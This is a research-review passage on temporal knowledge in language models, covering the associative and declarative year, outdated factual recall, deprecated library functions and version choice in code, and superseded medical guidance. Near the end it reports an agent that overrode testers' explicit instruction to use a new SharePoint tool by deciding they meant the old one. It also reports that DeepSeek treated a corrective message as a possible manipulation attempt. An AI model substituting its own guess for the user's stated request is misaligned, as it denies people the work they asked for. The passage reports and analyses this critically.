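The question "Who is the British prime minister?" contains no date. People automatically fill in today's date, but a language model has no clock, and its corpus contains a different answer for each period. The model can mix these answers, as the formula for undated questions in the previous section predicts, or it can settle on a year and give that year's answer. Settling on a year helps only if the model's estimate of the present date is roughly right and affects which of the competing facts it recalls.

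### Two measures of the current year

Verb tense shows what a writer takes the present to be. After "In 1960 there", English text usually continues with "was", and after "In 2040 there", with "will". This gave van Adrichem and colleagues their first measure, the associative year. It is the first year $y$ for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future:

$$p(\text{was, were} \mid \text{In } y \text{ there}) < p(\text{is, are, will} \mid \text{In } y \text{ there})$$

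The present and future tenses are counted together because "In 2025 there is" could continue with an event that hasn't happened yet. For every model tested, these five words accounted for over 90% of the probability on average.

The declarative year is the year a model gives when asked directly what year it is. The researchers averaged its answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

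They measured the associative year in 13 base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. On average, it was 10 months away from the training cutoff. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Training cutoff | Associative year | Best-matching Wikipedia version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW 7B | Early 2023 | 2021 | January 2020 |
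| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

Eight of the 13 associative years were too early, four matched the cutoff year and one was too late. A version of the prompt that included a month gave slightly closer dates on average, but it gave January 2029 for OLMo 2 7B.

The last column of the table gives the perplexity estimate from *Dated Data*, which was off by 2.7 years on average. This estimate is a worse guide to the training cutoff, but it shows which versions of a text a model predicts best. Llama 3.1 switches tense at 2022, yet the Wikipedia pages it predicts best are from 2019. A model can therefore date the present roughly correctly and still predict older versions of a text best.

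The switch in tense also appeared with other sentences, including some that put the verb before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2019." It disappeared when the sentence named an event instead of a year. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models still preferred the past tense, although those games took place in 2026 and the models' data ends in 2023.

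### Where the two years come from

The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 2's training data, so researchers could count how often each verb tense followed "In [year] there". The counts implied a current year of 2020 in a sample of the general web corpus and 2024 in the smaller, selected mix used second in training. The models' implied current year also rose, from 2021 to 2023 for the 1B version and from 2022 to 2024 for the 7B version.

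The associative year thus seems to follow frequencies in the text, as outdated answers do, but the result is fairly accurate, probably because the measure compares tenses within a single year. People have written far more about 2008 than about 2022, but this doesn't affect the result as long as most of what they wrote about 2022 is in the past tense.

The total amount of text about each year could matter more for the declarative year. In OLMo 2's pretraining data, the most frequent year after the word "In" was 2008 in the web corpus and 2010 in the selected mix. The two models' declarative years were 2015 and 2016 after the first training stage, and 2011 and 2016 after the second. After the second stage, the 1B model's answers varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 years. The models assigned only about 4–6% probability to these years, so their answers were little better than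 guesses.

After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the first step of post-training, both models instead answered 2023 to every prompt, with a probability of 60% for the 1B model and 53% for the 7B model. The most frequent year in the examples was also 2023.

The fine-tuning might have worked by teaching the models to answer questions, or by showing them the year 2023 many times. To separate these effects, the researchers fine-tuned the 1B model again on altered examples. When they removed every example with a number of 1000 or above, the model consistently answered 2021, but assigned it a probability of only 19%. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. Practice in answering questions made the model consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined which year it gave.

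### Changing one year without the other

If a model had a single internal estimate of the current year, both measures would depend on it. Van Adrichem's team looked for such an estimate in OLMo 2 7B, which processes text through 32 layers.

For the associative year, the researchers found that a single direction in the model's activations controlled the verb tense in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. When they gave the model a prompt with one year and replaced the value along that direction with the value from a prompt with another year, the tense changed to suit the second year. With a random direction, the model produced the expected tense only 14% of the time, which is how often both years called for the same tense.

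To study the declarative year, researchers switched off parts of the model at each token of differently worded prompts, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The parts that affected the answer varied with the wording. The most influential token was often the first in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time.

A further experiment is more convincing, because failing to find a shared mechanism doesn't prove that there is none. The researchers edited a small part of the 1B model's weights to try to move either the declarative or the associative year to each of eight targets between 1988 and 2223. Edits to the declarative year hit all eight targets and left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. Edits to the associative year brought it within six years of every target and left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023.

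Changing the date in a prompt also affects the declarative year far more than the associative year. The researchers fine-tuned the 1B model with the line "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. They then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The declarative year matched the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, and the associative year did so in 1.7%.

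That 1.7% is six years out of 351, and it makes the failure look worse than it would be in ordinary use. The associative year was always between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must fall within those twelve years. People normally supply dates near the cutoff, and for those dates the tense matched about half the time. Some of those matches may be coincidence, because the associative year also stayed near 2020 when the prompt gave a much earlier date.

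Other models varied widely in how often each year exactly matched the one in the prompt:

| Model | Declarative year matched | Associative year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemma 3 27B did worse than Gemma 3 12B on both measures. But one of the two largest models tested had the best result for tense, and the leading commercial models could do even better.

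### Which year's facts a model recalls

A model's use of tense is a poor guide to how current its facts are. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics, with three wordings for each. The base models, whose associative years were 2023 and 2024, gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time. In 81% of cases they gave a real but older answer, and in the rest they made one up.

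The models may not have learned some of the latest answers. The wording of the questions probably also contributed, because pages from every year contain the phrase "the most recent Summer Olympics", followed by different cities depending on the year. The fine-tuned versions declined to answer more than half the questions, and the answers they did give fit a date closer to the cutoff.

Zhao and colleagues found Llama 2's lag of about three years using a dataset called TAQA. GPT-4 wrote the dataset's questions from Wikipedia tables with entries for every year from 2010 to 2023. The researchers checked 200 of the questions by hand and found 92.5% of them sound.

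F1 measures the overlap in words between a model's answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest Llama 2 model had an F1 score of 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when an answer from any year since 2000 counted. Many of its replies were therefore wrong for 2022 but right, or partly right, for another year.

Fine-tuning towards 2022 raised the first score to 27.9. To test whether practice with the question style was enough, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on TAQA questions paired with answers from random years. This generally didn't move it towards recent answers. Fine-tuning on Natural Questions, an older set of questions, moved it towards 2017. The years of the example answers therefore mattered, as they did for OLMo 2's declarative year.

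The training worked best for 2019. Models trained towards 2010 or 2015 also did better on their target years than models trained towards 2022 did on theirs, presumably because the corpus had more text about the earlier years. A variant of the method allowed for such gaps by teaching the model to give the latest answer it knew and state its year. Its score for 2022 was slightly lower, at 25.7, but it gave more answers that had been right at some point.

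Zhu and colleagues' comparison of older and newer forecasting questions comes from their benchmark, FreshBench. They turn a model's two accuracies, $a_{\text{old}}$ and $a_{\text{new}}$, and the numbers of questions, $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$, into a test statistic:

$$z = \frac{a_{\text{old}} - a_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{a_{\text{old}}(1-a_{\text{old}})}{n_{\text{old}}} + \dfrac{a_{\text{new}}(1-a_{\text{new}})}{n_{\text{new}}}}}$$

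A large positive $z$ counts as nostalgia bias and a large negative $z$ as neophilia bias. For 30 models, the researchers compared questions that closed in the 20 months before release with those from three older periods, going back 80 months. Nostalgia became more pronounced as the questions got older. With 90 comparisons, chance alone would produce four or five apparent cases of each bias at the usual 5% threshold. Mistral 7B showed neophilia in one period and nostalgia in the other two, which the researchers attributed to random variation.

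Zhu and colleagues also measured how well models predicted newly published text, using the loss per character. A loss that rises for articles published closer to a model's release suggests nostalgia. The loss rose for BBC news but stayed almost flat for new Wikipedia articles, about 98% of which turned out to cover historical subjects. For new scientific papers, it fell sharply around March 2024, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that scientists had begun to write more like language models. A model could therefore look more up to date without knowing any more recent science.

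### How a year in the question selects a fact

Models can choose between old and new facts when the question names a year. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied four models with 7 to 8 billion weights using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They used only facts for which a model correctly gave different answers for at least two separate years.

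Each layer of these models has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. The researchers blocked attention to the year from different places in the sentence and found that information about the year reached the answer by two routes.

In the first, the early and middle layers add information about the year to the tokens of the person's name, giving the model something like a representation of "Ronaldo in 2010". When the researchers copied the activations at the end of the name from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the answer for the copied year became more likely and the answer for the prompt's own year less likely. Answers for other years hardly changed.

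In the second route, information about the year passes directly to the last token before the answer, and feed-forward parts in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one answer. The effects of the two routes are roughly additive and together account for 69–90% of the year's effect. The first route contributed more for offices that people held, and the second for sports teams.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, had already identified individual attention heads that matter for dated facts. They removed connections $e$ inside a model and measured how much less likely the correct answer $o$ became for a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and a year $T$:

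$$S(e, T) = \log p(o \mid s, r, T) - \log p_{\text{without } e}(o \mid s, r, T)$$

Park and colleagues kept only the connections with high scores, which left a small circuit for each fact. In Llama 2, two heads appeared in almost all the circuits for facts tied to a date, but in none for facts that don't change, such as the number of sides of a triangle. They called these temporal heads and found others in two more models.

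| Model | Dated facts, before → after | Unchanging facts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The table gives the average probability of the correct answer before and after the researchers switched off a model's temporal heads. The effect is specific to dated facts but modest, so other parts of the models must also carry information about the year. The heads responded to indirect dates too, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", though less strongly. In one example, adding a temporal head's output from a clearly dated prompt corrected the model's answer for Russia's president from Putin to Medvedev.

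The feed-forward parts are harder to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song therefore used transcoders in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026). A transcoder is a wider network that imitates a feed-forward part using many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 31 features that responded to years in general and about 40 for each year from 2020 to 2024. Some of the year-specific features also responded to people and events of the time, including one that responded to the coronavirus pandemic.

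Suppressing the 31 general features lowered the model's F1 score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, on a scale of 0 to 1. Suppressing 31 random features lowered it only to 0.74. Answers from other years also became more likely, so the model wasn't simply falling back on the answer it would have given to an undated question, for which the score was 0.51.

Amplifying the features for a particular year worked much less well. On questions that didn't name 2020, it raised the score for that year's answers from 0.07 to 0.18, while naming the year in the question gave 0.35. Govindan and colleagues suggest that words such as "most recent", which they left in the questions, may have counteracted the amplification. A model appears to need these features to use a date, but activating them isn't enough to make it answer as if it were that year.

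### Putting the date in a prompt

Developers often include the current date in the system prompt, as Meta does for Llama 3. This helps a model give the correct year, but it doesn't necessarily change which facts the model recalls. A model could correctly give the year as 2026 and then name someone who left office in 2022 as the current officeholder.

How often this happens is unclear. In the experiment with 351 years, van Adrichem and colleagues measured the stated year and the tense, but not answers to factual questions. Niwa's team put the year in the same sentence as the fact, and a date several paragraphs earlier may not have the same effect.

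Putting a year in the question has better support. Hossain and colleagues found that models named the later office-holder far more often when a short date came before the question than when they were told to be up to date. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five example questions with answers from 2022 raised Llama 2's score from 17.2 to 27.4, almost as much as fine-tuning did. Some of that gain may have come from the examples rather than the date, and most answers were still wrong.

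Both tests used years that the models' training data at least partly covered. A date after the training cutoff can't make a model give an answer it never learned.

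## Code: deprecated functions and old library versions

Outdated answers are easiest to measure in code, because a program can do most of the checking. Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain and publish in numbered, dated versions. Deprecation notices show which functions are outdated, and researchers can install a particular version and check automatically whether it contains the function a model used. They can also count how often the old and new functions appear in public code.

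### Completing code that uses an old or new function

For *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, the first study of the problem, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement from the documentation of eight Python libraries. For example, the developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated `torch.gels` in August 2019 in favor of `torch.lstsq`, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in June 2021 in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

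The researchers searched public repositories and found 9,022 pieces of code that used a deprecated function and 19,103 that used a replacement. They cut each piece off just before the line with the function and had seven models write the next line. Only 9–23% of completions used either the deprecated function or its replacement. The table shows how often those completions used the deprecated one.

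| Model | Used either function | Deprecated, after old code | Deprecated, after new code | Deprecated, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen 6B | 22.7% | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3% | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4% | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2% | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The code before the gap mattered far more than the choice of model. That code works much like a date in a question, because variable names and neighboring functions indicate which period it comes from. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of old and new prompts. With equal numbers of each, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49% instead of 37%.

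Completing old code with a deprecated function can be correct, because the project may use a library version that doesn't have the replacement. Completions of newer code, whose author had already switched to the replacement, are better evidence of a preference for outdated functions. The models still chose the deprecated function in 9–18% of these cases.

The rates also varied by library, from below 20% for NumPy to 50–70% for PyTorch. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that PyTorch did worse because many of its deprecated functions, such as `torch.lstsq`, had only moved to a new module. Programs use the old and new functions in the same way, so the surrounding code gives few clues about which one to use. To test this, the researchers measured how many variable and function names the old and new code had in common. The overlap was greatest for the Transformers library, where models used the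 deprecated function 40–100% of the time. But this similarity can't be the whole explanation, because seaborn, a charting library, had the least overlap and still had rates of 20–60%.

All seven models are now obsolete. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review from October, lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra among the current models and notes that most techniques for improving generated code were tested on models that have since been replaced. The old figures are still cited. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) reports that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated. That percentage covers only the completions that used either the deprecated function or its replacement, so deprecated functions appeared in about 5% of all GPT-3.5's completions.

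### Functions that change between versions

A model that always used the newest function would do well on a test of deprecated functions, but it would break projects that run on older versions. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know what is correct for a particular version. They examined about 70,000 files in which public projects list the libraries they need, and found that many projects use versions several years old. They then chose the most widely used versions of three scientific libraries: ten each of PyTorch and NumPy, and nine of SciPy.

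For each version, the researchers compared the official documentation with the installed library to find which functions it had and what parameters, or inputs, each took. They called a function stable if it had the same parameters in every version covered, and evolving if the maintainers had added, removed or changed it between those versions.

The benchmark has about 124,000 items of three kinds. In the first, the model must fill in a missing function call in code from a real project. In the second, it must name a function from a description that leaves out the name. In the third, it must give the parameters a function takes in a given version.

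| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 52.6 |

To calculate the overall score, the researchers first combine a model's scores on stable functions, $S_v$, and evolving functions, $E_v$, for each version $v$:

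$$B_v = \frac{2 S_v E_v}{S_v + E_v}$$

This harmonic mean is high only if both scores are high. They then average over the $N$ combinations of library $\ell$ and task $t$, with two deductions:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell,t}\left(\overline{B} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Std}_v(E_v) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\ell,t}\right)$$

Here $\overline{B}$ is the average of $B_v$ over all versions, and $A_{\ell,t}$ is the rate of anachronistic errors. The standard deviation penalizes a model whose accuracy on evolving functions varies between versions. GPT-5.4 ranks above GPT-5.5 mainly because its accuracy varied less.

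The main result is that the accuracy gap between stable and evolving functions widens in newer library versions, which averages over all versions hide. On PyTorch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 5.6 points worse on evolving functions than on stable ones in the oldest version, and 11.5 points worse in the newest. For GPT-5.1, the gap grew from 7.5 to 24.8 points. Accuracy on stable functions barely changed across versions.

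### Why accuracy falls in newer versions

Larger models showed the decline too. Among the three Qwen3.5 models, trained on the same corpus with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters, the larger ones scored higher throughout, but all three models' scores fell almost in parallel from older to newer library versions.

The training cutoff explains only part of the drop in accuracy on newer library versions. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every version tested, yet they were still less accurate on evolving functions in the newer versions. Among models with cutoffs partway through the range, accuracy on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the earlier drop to how much code using each version existed by the time of training.

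This is consistent with frequency in pretraining playing a role, but it doesn't establish that the models preferred older functions. Stable functions existed throughout the period and had years to appear in public code, whereas a function added in the latest version is always classed as evolving. A model might get such a function wrong because it never learned it.

The errors help to separate these possibilities. When a model names the wrong function, LibEvoBench classifies the answer as invalid if the function exists in the version being tested, anachronistic if it exists only in other versions, and unknown if it exists in none. Anachronistic answers rarely exceeded 2% on evolving functions. The researchers warn against concluding that models keep versions apart, because models tended to fall back on common functions that work in most versions. A deprecated function that the maintainers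 haven't yet removed would also count as invalid rather than anachronistic, so the benchmark misses some of the errors that the 2024 study measured.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models confuse versions more than they invent things, but their results are mixed. Given descriptions of evolving PyTorch functions, GPT-5.1 invented a name 34% of the time and named the wrong existing function 10% of the time. GPT-5.4 invented a name 5% of the time and named the wrong existing function 8.5% of the time. Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain many of the weaker model's errors.

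Confusion between library versions was easier to see in function parameters. When models listed a function's parameters from memory, 4–14% of the parameters they gave belonged to a different version. In real code the rate was at most about 3%, perhaps because a program usually needs only a few of a function's parameters, so a model can leave out those it predicts with less confidence.

### Stating the version

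Cipollone and colleagues tested whether telling models the library version helps them complete code. They first added a description of the missing function, with its name removed, to the prompts, which raised accuracy by 10–20 points. Adding the version number then brought almost no further improvement, which suggests that the models had not learned which functions belong to which version.

Adding descriptions from the libraries' documentation helped, but the gain doesn't show how well models would do with a full manual. Unfinished code often leaves it unclear what the programmer wanted to do next, and a description clears that up even for a function that has never changed. Adding the version number didn't help, which is more informative. Putting a year in a question helped models recall the right officeholder, so a version number should help in the same way. One possible reason it doesn't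 is that tutorials and code files often aren't labeled with the version they were written for, just as many web pages are undated.

The models had no tools in these tests and could not reason before answering. Cipollone and colleagues chose this setup, arguing that even an agent writes most function calls from memory and looks something up only when it detects that it lacks information. An old function that still runs produces no error that would prompt the agent to check it.

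The PyTorch tests were also repeated with reasoning for three models. Scores rose, but the gap for GPT-5.1 still grew from 5.2 points in the oldest version to 21.7 in the newest. Stating the version now helped slightly more, by 1.7 to 2.8 points on evolving functions.

In a final test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web-search tool and received 16,444 PyTorch prompts that stated the version. It never searched. This is weaker evidence about agents than it appears, because the model was instructed to output only the missing code, and an agent building a whole project has more opportunity to look things up.

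### The versions models choose

LibEvoBench sets the library version in advance, whereas Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, let ten models choose the version. Their benchmark, PinTrace, has 1,000 Stack Overflow questions posted between 2020 and 2025, covering 267 Python libraries. In the main experiment, they prompted the models to write a version number next to each library used.

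The median version each model chose was released 9 to 31 months before that model's training cutoff. Kimi K2.5 had the shortest lag and Qwen3.5 397B the longest, but neither developer publishes a cutoff for its model, so the researchers used the answers the models gave when prompted. Such answers are often wrong, and GPT-OSS's was off by almost three years in the LLMLagBench results. GPT-5.4 has a published cutoff of August 2025, and its median choice was released about 16 months earlier.

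Some lag is reasonable, since three quarters of the questions date from before 2023 and some may concern older versions. But the models also chose the same versions surprisingly often. Across all ten, 75% of the version labels for requests, a library for fetching web pages, were 2.31.0, although requests has more than 50 published versions. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that a version released years before the cutoff appears in far more documentation and project files than a recent one. That would produce this pattern, but they didn't count those appearances.

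Old versions can be dangerous because they lack later security fixes. Depending on the model, 36.7–55.7% of tasks included at least one library version with a publicly recorded vulnerability. Between 72% and 91% of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff. The training data could therefore have included them, though the model would also have had to link each vulnerability to the exact versions it affected.

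These percentages overstate the risk from old choices in two ways. The researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, which excludes the safest ones. When a library had no version number, they also assumed it was the latest release as of February 2026. The most common vulnerable entry, Django 6.0.1, probably came from this rule, because it was released in January 2026, after almost all the models' cutoffs.

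Choosing old library versions also made programs fail. On a separate set of programming tasks, 91% of DeepSeek V3.2's answers installed and passed an automated check under Python 3.10, compared with 34% under Python 3.12. Python 3.12 no longer includes a component that many older libraries need for installation.

The researchers then tried to improve the models' choices by changing the prompt. Telling models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities had little effect. The share of affected tasks fell from 46.2% to 44.0% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 50.5% to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving the models a list of safer versions, selected from a vulnerability database, lowered the share to 10.9% for GPT-5.4 and 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some risk remained because a few libraries had no version without a known vulnerability and because models added libraries that weren't on the list.

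A model told only to be safe, or given the instruction to be up to date that Hossain and colleagues tried, has to work out the answer from memory, whereas a list supplies it. Developers can also supply documentation files written for agents, but models sometimes ignore the specifications they receive. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) measures this problem, which the section on correcting models covers.

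### Agents that can look things up

A coding agent can check for the latest version of a library before choosing one. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested how often two late-2026 agents do this: Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They wrote 60 tasks across six systems for sharing software and ran each task three times. The tasks called for a feature without naming a library.

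| System | Claude Opus 5.5, not latest version | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, not latest version |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automation) | 100% | 100% |
| Maven (Java) | 20% | 63% |
| Cargo (Rust) | 12% | 8% |
| Go | 10% | 13% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0% | 0% |
| PyPI (Python) | 0% | 0% |
| All | 29% | 39% |

The differences mostly reflect how the agents added libraries. For JavaScript and Python, they usually ran a command that finds the latest version. GitHub Actions has no such command, and both agents wrote version numbers from memory every time. For example, they used version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1.

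For Java, Opus looked up versions in the official online index in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. Looking them up didn't always help. DeepSeek twice searched an index that was out of date. In another run, it found that the latest release of a database component was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability."

These results don't show how much of the problem comes from a preference for outdated versions, because Sharma and colleagues counted any version other than the latest as stale, even when the latest came out after the model's cutoff. They do show that access to tools removes the problem only when the agent normally checks versions as it works. The agents often wrote version numbers without checking, which supports part of Cipollone and colleagues' argument, but Opus's Java runs show that a current agent can look them up without a specific instruction.

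Sharma and colleagues also built a program that blocks an old version and tells the agent which one to use. The agents usually complied, but DeepSeek sometimes suspected an attack, reasoning in one run that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message might be an attempt to manipulate it. Opus applied the same corrections without voicing suspicion. Claude Code's instructions tell the model to treat such messages as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode showed them as errors from the agent's own tools.

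### Established tools and reasonable caution

An older choice is sometimes the right one. Opus and DeepSeek both chose old versions of the programming language Kotlin for a project that had to run on Java 7, because newer versions no longer supported it. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (Mahmud et al., 2026) explains that Android apps may also need to run on older phones that lack a replacement function. Developers therefore often keep both the old function and its replacement, and have the app check which version of Android the phone is running.

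Choosing between competing libraries is less clear-cut because neither is necessarily outdated. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models on 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. The models used pandas, a data-analysis library from 2010, in 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative from 2020. For the initial code of a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, from 2018.

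These preferences could come from the same imbalance in training data that favors deprecated functions, but pandas and Flask are not deprecated. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that established libraries often produce more reliable code and work with more existing software. They identified the newer alternatives by how quickly the projects were gaining GitHub stars, which measures interest rather than suitability.

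The evidence of poor choices is stronger where models used a library for no clear reason. In 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use NumPy, at least one response used it. For projects that needed high performance, the programming language a model recommended most highly matched the one it used most often in only 7 of 40 cases. Models often recommended other languages but wrote the code in Python, so being able to identify a better option wasn't enough to make them use it. Early evidence suggests that coding agents use a wider range of libraries, which the section on whether model output keeps old practices in place discusses further.

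The SharePoint agent is a harder case because it had some reason to be cautious. In the evaluation Microsoft describes, the agent wrote in its reasoning that someone might have released a new standalone tool, but concluded that the old generator was still the standard approach. When testers told it to use the new tool, it decided that they were being imprecise and must have meant the old one.

Microsoft blames the new tool's name as well as the amount of training data. "SPFx CLI" means a command-line tool for the SharePoint Framework, which could also describe the old generator. Microsoft suggests that distinctive names such as Vite and Bun avoid this confusion. That is plausible, but the company reports no results comparing the same tool under two names and does not say how many times it ran the SharePoint test.

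Microsoft's guidance at the time was also unclear. When Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.23 of the SharePoint Framework in May, its command for installing the latest generally available version still installed the old generator. In the release notes, Microsoft scheduled the new tool's general availability for June, whereas its April roadmap had given September.

Even so, caution doesn't explain the agent's behavior. A cautious agent could have warned that the new tool was still a preview, or checked whether it existed. The agent in Microsoft's test did neither, and in its reasoning it mentioned no risk in using a preview. Its training data contained little about the new tool, and it treated this as evidence that the user must have meant something else, much as DeepSeek did when it decided that version 7 didn't exist.

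## Medicine: superseded guidelines and reversed findings

Researchers compare models' medical answers with dated documents, mainly clinical guidelines and evidence reviews, because a program can't check medical advice the way it checks code.

### How medical advice changes

Sometimes a single trial overturns a practice. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tight blood-sugar control for critically ill patients. Early evidence favored it, but in 2009 the NICE-SUGAR trial found that it increased deaths. Regulators also reverse decisions. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of Makena, a drug doctors had prescribed since 2011 to prevent premature birth, after a larger trial found no benefit.

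Other changes come from systematic reviews, which assess the trials on one question together. Cochrane, an international organization, publishes the best-known ones and updates many of them. *Facts Fade Fast* cites earlier studies which found that 20–30% of Cochrane reviews change their conclusions over time. In 2011, a Cochrane review was inconclusive about whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 it had concluded that they may help a little. In 2014, another review strongly supported giving premature babies probiotics to prevent a dangerous bowel disease, but its 2023 edition called for more trials.

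Cancer guidelines change especially often. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centers, issues four to six versions of its guideline for the most common type of lung cancer each year, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026).

Old editions stay in circulation because later papers and health websites have repeated them. *Facts Fade Fast* searched Dolma, an open training corpus from OLMo's developers, for the titles of Cochrane reviews and found that older reviews tended to appear more often. But an updated review often keeps its title, so these counts can't distinguish text about the old conclusion from text about the new one.

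### Reviews that changed their verdict

To build MedRevQA, the same researchers collected the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 of the results and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

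Some of the reviews are successive editions on the same question. The verdict changed for 512 of the 1,535 questions with more than one edition, and these make up MedChangeQA. The annotators checked all of them by hand.

Eight models then answered from memory. For each of the three verdicts, F1 combines how often a model was right when it gave that verdict with the share of that verdict's cases it found. The table shows the average over the three.

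| Model | F1, outdated verdicts | F1, latest verdicts | Answers matching the outdated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

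Six of the eight models scored higher against the outdated verdicts than against the current ones, and the researchers conclude that all eight rely on outdated knowledge. The scores are too weak to support that conclusion, because random guessing among the three possible verdicts would match the outdated one a third of the time, and the models matched it 32–41% of the time.

A merely cautious model would also look outdated on this test. "Not enough information" was the old verdict for 237 of the 512 questions but the latest verdict for only 160, so a model that knew no medicine and always gave this answer would match the old verdict 46% of the time and the latest 31% of the time.

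When researchers read through a large number of the models' answers, they found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. Mistral 24B, for example, endorsed probiotics for premature babies and cited the 2014 Cochrane review. Extra pretraining on biomedical papers didn't noticeably help PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, perhaps because that literature includes the old editions of reviews too.

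On the full MedRevQA, the average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The researchers put the models' training cutoffs in 2023, so missing data can't explain the drop from 2017 to 2022. Newer reviews might be harder to predict, but the drop is also consistent with models learning less from reviews that fewer pages mention.

Adding the abstract of the first PubMed search result to each question raised five models' F1 scores against the latest verdicts by 3 to 16 points, but the best score was still only 42.2.

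### Choosing between two editions of a guideline

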